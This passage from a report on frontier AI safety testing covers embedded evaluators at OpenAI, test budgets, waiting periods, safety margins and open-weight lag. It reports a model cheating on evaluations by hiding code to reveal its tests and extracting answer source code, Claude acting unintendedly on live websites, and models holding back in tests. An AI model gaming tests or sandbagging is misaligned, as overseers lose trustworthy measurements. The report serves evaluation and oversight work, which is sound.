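Apollo is very uncertain whether a model that conceals its aims would be much easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify developing the reviews. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it intends to carry out such reviews itself.

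The proposal would ease the time pressure that the Financial Times described. Pre-release tests need the final or nearly final model, so each extra day of testing can delay the release. Reviews of training can take place during training, and Apollo does not expect them to slow releases.

Its argument is mainly about models that act against their developers. For misuse, the final version is usually the right one to test, because outside actors will get that version unless they steal an earlier one. Earlier access would still help, because a tester could build and debug a scaffold on a checkpoint, then spend the last few days before release running it on the final model. If the hacking score fell sharply between two checkpoints for no obvious reason, the tester would also know to look for a hidden capability.

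Testing can continue after release. AISI suggests new tests when a model passes the previous best during training, when a developer adds tools or offers fine-tuning, and when outside advances let users get more from the model.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

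Six days later, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought such access should include. They wanted evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior staff who assess similar risks, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. They also wanted evaluators to be able to talk to staff one-to-one, control what they write, and keep their funding if the findings are unflattering.

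OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. Under these principles, developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their safeguards, whether tests can provoke such attempts, whether any have occurred in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would give them away.
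- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints and read records of the model's attempts and of the monitoring. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is to follow.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw reasoning.
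- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo's six people will put in about 100 person-weeks if they work full-time, and they will have far more information about how OpenAI trained the model than outside testers usually get. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four focuses on measuring how much a model could help an outside attacker, so the agreements will probably do little for now to narrow the elicitation gap in tests for misuse.

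The assessors also face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, so if the most capable model is internal-only, Transluce's public report will not cover that model's behaviour.

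Both organisations can explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, which would give readers a much clearer record than they have for most earlier tests. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

### Does this meet the September promise?

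Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx objects that employees point out things outsiders have overlooked, and that documents can't easily replace this because assessors have to know to ask for them.

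Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees before the November announcement. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

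OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. The company has long argued that such access needs strict security.

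The security concern is genuine, but Apollo Research points out that it differs between training data and training algorithms. Training data are valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk, so a developer can let evaluators analyse them on its own machines and limit how much leaves. A detail of a training algorithm may fit into a few sentences, and an evaluator who has learned it cannot forget it. Internal messages probably contain many such details. But financial auditors and chip factories handle comparable secrets under confidentiality agreements, so the risk seems to justify strict agreements more than a short list of permitted conversations.

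Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has not given the assessors what Altman promised. OpenAI describes these terms as a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Access and evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, argues that giving evaluators access to a company does not by itself produce evidence, and raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful.

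METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difference. METR had the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning, which is more than many testers get. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

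| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a much larger difference than AISI's bigger token budget made to its cyber time horizons. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. More time might have let METR close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, but deeper access to the same model would not have fixed the tasks.

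Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. OpenAI's September principles define such a claim as an assertion that can be tested against evidence and whose conditions, assumptions and limits are stated.

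Specific claims would help assessors check dangerous capability as well. If a developer claims only that a model "cannot break into hardened networks", an assessor does not know what to check. If the developer claims that the model failed in 50 runs of 100 million tokens each, with its safeguards off and web access on, the assessor knows what access is needed to check that claim. The assessor can then ask for the records of those runs, look for faults in the scaffold, and repeat some of the runs with a different scaffold.

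### Safety precautions that may lower scores

Testers increasingly have to restrict the model to protect people outside the test. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had already begun to revise its rules for high-risk tests after two incidents in third-party cyber evaluations, according to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*. The changes cover isolation, login credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run.

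These precautions are reasonable, but an outside actor will not follow them. How much they lower a score depends on the task. Browsing helped the retrained gpt-oss in biology but hardly at all in hacking. A newer model that searches more skilfully might lose more from working offline. Live internet access can also inflate a score if the model finds a published solution to the task.

A tester can replace the live internet with a saved collection of manuals, papers and software that leaves out known solutions. This keeps the model away from real websites while giving it some of what an attacker would have. The model still can't look up anything the tester didn't think to save, so the test report should state what the collection contained.

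## Setting a test budget to match outside actors

A developer has to decide how much effort to put into testing its model before it can say what outsiders could get the model to do. Company safety policies and EU rules both address this decision, but they contain very few numbers.

### What company policies and the law ask for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs the company's release decisions, says that tests should approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". A threat model describes who might cause a harm and how. Testers therefore use the model's most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers may also fine-tune the model.

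The framework's biology levels specify who the outside actors are. The "High" level concerns help for novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the "Critical" level partly concerns help for experts. The cybersecurity levels describe what the model can do, such as attacking hardened targets from start to finish, but don't specify the attacker's money, staff or time. The section on measuring capability sets no token budget, number of attempts or test length, so a tester who allows 2 million tokens and one who allows 50 million could both claim to follow it.

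OpenAI runs cheap automated tests on every model the framework covers, and reserves "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, for cases that need more evidence. If the automated scores stay below preset levels, an internal advisory group can decide that the model is below the danger threshold and recommend no further action. This saves money on weak models. But if the cheap tests miss a capability because of a low token cap, OpenAI may never run the deep dive that would have found it.

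OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound. The objection is fair, because OpenAI says it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments but doesn't say how much allowance it makes. The wording may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the critical cyber threshold.

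Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has separate provisions for risk reports and for outside review, including its timing and the reviewers' access. It was the third new version in ten weeks, according to Anthropic's list (2026), so a review lasting a few months could begin under one version and end under another.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers the misuse of both stolen and deployed models. A thief would have the weights and could retrain the model, so a test that matches this threat has to include retraining. Google DeepMind (2025) bases its risk assessments on "early-warning evaluations", which should flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. The April 2026 version also raised the company's security standard to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. According to an outside analysis,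 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the policy still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to test budgets, the median was 17%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion in that part would still score only 39%. The reviewers judged written commitments, so a company may test more thoroughly than its score suggests.

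The most relevant missing detail is how much risk a company will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A tester needs a numerical limit on risk to work out how many failed attempts are enough, and therefore how large the test budget should be.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, calls for elicitation that matches what realistic misuse actors could manage. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the Code as calling a testing time of "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the model's release,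 but the active work took three weeks, and it is unclear whether the access lasted until release day.

California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to stay vague, since a promise of 50 million tokens per attempt is much easier to break than a promise of state-of-the-art elicitation. A regulator could remove that incentive by requiring every framework to state a test budget.

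### Waiting periods

Several recent proposals would make developers wait before using a new model in their own research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists a speed limit on AI improving itself among its principles for legislation. The initial wait would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

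Anna Wang (annawang, 2026) proposes a broader restriction in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing for 10 days. That period might later rise to 90 days. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) wants the public to have the model for at least 90 days before the developer uses it to help build a successor.

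The table estimates how much a team could learn in each period. It assumes that one run takes 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median on AISI's hardest range) and that staff then need a full day to read the result and repair the scaffold.

| Period | Length | What has to wait | Rounds of running and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's proposal | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | 3, rising to 32 |
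| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Research to improve later models | 5 |
| EU Code | 20 business days, or about 28 days | Nothing, as it sets evaluators' time | 10 |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days at first | Research to improve later models | 21 to 32 |
| Patel's proposal | At least 90 days in public use | Building the successor | 32 |

Starting a hundred runs at once gives a better estimate of the success rate but does not add a round. Five rounds may be enough to fix an obvious fault in a scaffold, but probably not to develop a new way of attacking a hardened network.

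None of these lengths appears to rest on a measured curve of what more testing reveals, and nobody seems to have published such a curve in testers' working days. Amodei's wait is meant instead as a "control rod" on the speed of AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested how well a wait would do this, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days, because research continued with older models that were only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short for slowing research.

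Wang's reason for a longer wait, which has more to do with testing, is that more capable models may develop problems that take longer to appear, for example when many copies work together or when a model keeps memories between tasks. That supports lengthening the wait over time, but not any particular number of days.

Patel proposes recruiting the public as testers, which would bring in far more labour and variety than any hired team. He argues for this mainly as a way to find alignment problems. For misuse testing, the drawback is that the outside actors whom testers are trying to anticipate would also have access to the model.

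### One test against three actors

Suppose a tester runs 80 hacking tasks ten times each. At AISI's average of $10 a run, this costs $8,000. An actor with $1 million could buy 100,000 such runs and use them all on one target. The actor would spend 125 times as much as the tester overall, but 10,000 times as much on that target, because the tester spent only $100 on each task.

An attacker gets the full advantage only on a task he can reset, such as attacking a private copy of the target's software. Instead of 100,000 short runs, he could buy almost 6,000 long ones at $168 each, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range.

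The next table extends the comparison to three actors. Their money, labour, time and access are invented for illustration.

| | Lone novice | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for compute | $2,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| Skilled labour | None | 5 person-years | 400 person-years |
| Time | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Access | Public interface | Many public accounts and retrained open-weight models | Stolen weights |
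| Runs at $10 | 200 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Runs at $168 | 11 | 5,952 | About 595,000 |
| Tester's cost for ten times as many $10 runs on one target | $20,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |

The last row is based on testers making ten times as many attempts as the actor. If the two are equally skilled, the chance that every test attempt fails and the actor then succeeds is at most about 3.5%. A tester can afford ten times the novice's attempts on several targets. A large developer could afford ten times the criminal group's attempts on one or two targets, perhaps by using its own chips. For the state, a developer might find the money but not enough staff.

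Suppose the testers are six skilled people working for four weeks, or 24 person-weeks. They have a large advantage over a novice, who would not know how to repair a scaffold. The criminal group has 260 person-weeks, nearly eleven times as many. More compute can replace some of that labour, particularly if a model can redesign its own scaffold, but nobody has measured how much. The testers can also start with advantages the criminals lack, such as a helpful-only model, the developer's advice and tasks with known solutions.

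A test budget that matches one novice is also too small if thousands of people have the same idea. A thousand novices with $2,000 each could make 200,000 attempts, twice as many as the criminal group. Most would probably repeat each other's mistakes, so they would be much less likely to find a working method than 200,000 independent attempts would. But only one of them has to find a method and post it online for the others to use it.

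In biology, an actor's compute budget is a much weaker guide to what they can do. The heaviest user in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost well under a dollar at AISI's average rate. The scarce resources were practice, equipment and time at the bench. A novice who worked full-time for three months would have about 520 hours, compared with at most 156 for a participant in the trial. To match that novice, a tester would have to pay participants to stay in the laboratory more than three times as long, rather than buy more tokens.

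### Matching the actor's access

These differences suggest that a tester should settle access first, because no amount of compute can make up for a model that refuses the task. The tester should have at least the access that the actor could obtain by the end of the period the claim covers. If the actor is a novice using a closed model, a helpful-only version is a safe substitute for whatever trick he might find to get around refusals. If the actor can download or steal the weights, the tester also needs to retrain the model.

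OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss supports this step, since most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. But testers also need to use their access on the dangerous task itself, or on one very similar to it. The testers who missed Oak's hidden hacking skill were allowed to retrain the model, but never retrained it on a hacking puzzle.

Access can also change after the test. Under the OpenAI framework, opening a model to fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding significant features may be reasons to reassess it. This is sensible because each change can let actors who could only write prompts do much more.

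Sometimes a tester can't safely give a model everything an outside actor could, as when Anthropic suspended live internet access in its evaluations. The tester should then list the difference as a condition of the result, because a larger token budget may not make up for it.

### When to stop adding compute

Once access is settled, the tester can raise the token budget until the score stops improving. One possible threshold for stopping comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who consider growth weak when the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from the last doubling of the budget.

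The 80-task test is slightly too small to apply this rule with confidence. A gain of one point per tenfold increase in budget is about 0.3 points per doubling, so the score counts as flat if no more than two of the 800 runs succeed in the second half of their token budget. But a difference of two successes could easily be luck. Even if no run succeeded that late, the true share could be as high as 0.37% at 95% confidence, which corresponds to 1.2 points per tenfold increase. The tester would need about 1,000 runs without a late success to show that growth was below one point per tenfold increase. Those runs would cost at least $10,000, which is small compared with the cost of staff.

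If the curve is flat, extra tokens can add little, provided that it does not steepen again. If a model gains one point per tenfold increase in tokens, an actor who gives each attempt 1,000 times as many tokens gains about three points. With AISI's hypothetical model, which gains 18 points per tenfold increase, the same actor would gain up to 54 points.

The rule fails on long tasks where the score is zero. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million would have seen the score stay at zero and stopped too early. A score of zero should therefore never count as saturation. On such tasks, the tester can instead plot the number of steps completed and keep raising the budget while that number rises.

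The scaffold can also cause a curve to flatten, and newer models can use far more tokens than older ones, so the tester should find the flat part again for each new model and after each major change to the agent.

Raising the budget for every task wastes money. If the model has solved half of the 80 tasks at $10 a run, running the other 40 ten times each with ten times the tokens would cost about $40,000. If the score is still rising, the tester can choose the few tasks closest to the danger threshold and spend much more on those. The tester should spend at least part of the budget this way because an outside actor concentrates money on the target they want.

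### What a second team adds

Even after the curve flattens, a team with different ideas may do better. The tester can check by giving a second team the same model, access and number of attempts, without showing them the first team's agent. Project Naptime's result compared with Meta's original test, and Palisade's result on high-school puzzles, suggest that using a second team can reveal more than increasing the tokens again. The two teams should also exchange agents at the end, because combining their approaches may solve tasks that neither team solved alone.

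The overlap between the teams' successes gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the first team solves A tasks, the second solves B and both solve C of the same ones, the estimated number of solvable tasks is

N = A × B / C.

Suppose the first team solves 40 of the 80 tasks and the second solves 44. If they have 36 solved tasks in common, they have solved 48 different tasks and the estimated number of solvable tasks is about 49, so they have probably missed only one. If they have only 30 in common, they have solved 54 and the estimate is about 59, which leaves about five that a third team might solve.

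This works well only if the teams are independent and all the solvable tasks are about equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will solve the easy tasks, and they may read the same papers or use the same software, so their results will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method can therefore show that the tester should continue, but it gives weaker evidence that the tester can stop.

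Developers who don't want to give another team their best scaffold can still run the same model in the strongest open-source scaffold and publish both scores. If the open-source scaffold scores higher, the developer's own tests understate what anyone who downloads that scaffold can do with the model.

A confirmed success by the second team overrides the first team's failures. If the second team makes a similar effort and gains almost nothing, the tester has only a modest reason to stop, because teams vary so much.

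### Sizing the safety margin

A safety margin has to cover whatever the teams have missed. Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A safety framework that METR (2025) hosts on its website calls for "appropriate safety margins", but it is difficult to decide how large an appropriate margin is.

A tester can at least build the margin from parts that other people can check. One simple version is

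margin = g × log₁₀(R) + e + m,

where g is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, R is the actor's tokens per attempt divided by the tester's, e allows for ideas that neither team found, and m allows for better methods before the next test.

Suppose a model scores 20% and the developer has decided to add safeguards at 50%. The score is still rising by 5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens per attempt, and the actor can afford 100 times as many as the tester used, which adds 10 points. A second team had raised the score by 6 points, so the tester allows another 6 for a third. The tester also expects better methods to add 8 points in the six months before the next test. The adjusted score is then 44%, which is below the threshold. If the score were rising by 18 points per tenfold increase instead of 5, the adjusted score would be 70% and the developer would need the safeguards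 now.

The formula is crude. Its parts can overlap, since a new scaffold may help mainly by using tokens better, or they can reinforce each other. It also treats a point gained on easy tasks as equal to one gained on hard tasks. But outsiders can dispute the 6 or the 8, which they couldn't do if the margin were only an advisory group's general impression.

The 24-point margin in the example would have been too small for some past gains. Naptime raised the top score on Meta's buffer-overflow test from 0.05 to 1.00, and changing the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on the CORE-Bench tasks from 51% to 95%. But if the margin were large enough to cover the largest of these gains, almost every model would count as dangerous. It is better to test several scaffolds to find the poor ones, and to use the margin for the smaller gains that remain.

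The margin also can't cover harms that the tasks don't represent. If all 80 tasks are self-contained puzzles, adding 24 points does not show what the model could do on a network with defenders. The margin doesn't account for a model that holds back in tests, either. OpenAI's framework addresses this by calling for elicitation that overcomes the holding back, or a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried.

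### Retesting as prices and methods change

A test budget that matches an outside actor's on release day will gradually fall short of what that actor can do. Suppose the price of a run halves every six months. The criminal group's $1 million then buys 100,000 runs at release and 400,000 a year later. Better scaffolds can also make each run more effective.

OpenAI says that it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", which leaves the timing open. Google DeepMind was more specific in the first version of its framework, from 2024. It aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that includes better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its early-warning tests were supposed to leave enough margin for capability gains between rounds.

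The tester can also use m, the allowance for new methods, to set the date. In the example, the tester allowed 8 points for six months. If, after two months, somebody publishes a scaffold that adds 10 points on a similar public benchmark, the allowance is used up and the tester should not wait the remaining four months. Nor should the tester wait after a large fall in price, an offer of fine-tuning or a report of successful misuse.

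OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and after only 25 more days of evaluations it concluded that the model had. Even that is longer than Anthropic's current wait. A developer that took the initial uncertainty as permission to release the model would have made a serious mistake.

Repeating an existing test is cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, twelve runs on AISI's hardest range use about $2,000 of compute, so repeating them every month for a year would cost about $24,000. Replacing the test once models have beaten it costs far more, since building that range took five months. A credible retesting plan therefore needs staff to keep building harder tests as well as money to run the old ones.

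### Open weights and the six-month lag

Retesting protects the public only if the developer can act on the result. Once the developer has published the model's weights, other people have their own copies and can remove any safeguard it adds, so a later test can do little more than warn defenders.

The margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover the model's whole useful life from the start. In the illustration, the closed model's adjusted score of 44% included an allowance of 8 points for six months of new methods. If methods improved at that rate for three years, the allowance would be 48 points and the adjusted score 84%. The same model could therefore be acceptable as a closed release but too dangerous to release with open weights. Testing before an open release should also include retraining by more than one team, because later tests cannot stop the release.

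Testing closed models gives some warning of what open ones will soon do. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that lag applied to AISI's hardest range, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by about March or April 2027. The lag may differ for this task, and it could grow or shrink, but a government that waits for a dangerous open-weight model before strengthening its networks will have wasted most of the warning.

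The lag also limits how long safeguards on a closed model can hold an actor back, because after six or seven months the actor may be able to download an equally capable model and retrain it. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It may do so only if it acknowledges the change publicly, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

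The lag between closed and open-weight models can be shorter for a skilled actor than it is on average. If testers run the open-weight model as its developer released it, they miss any capability the criminal group in the example could add with a year of retraining and scaffold work. To estimate the lag for that group, a tester would have to spend as much money and labour on the open-weight model as the group could, then compare the result with what the same people could get from the closed model through its public interface.
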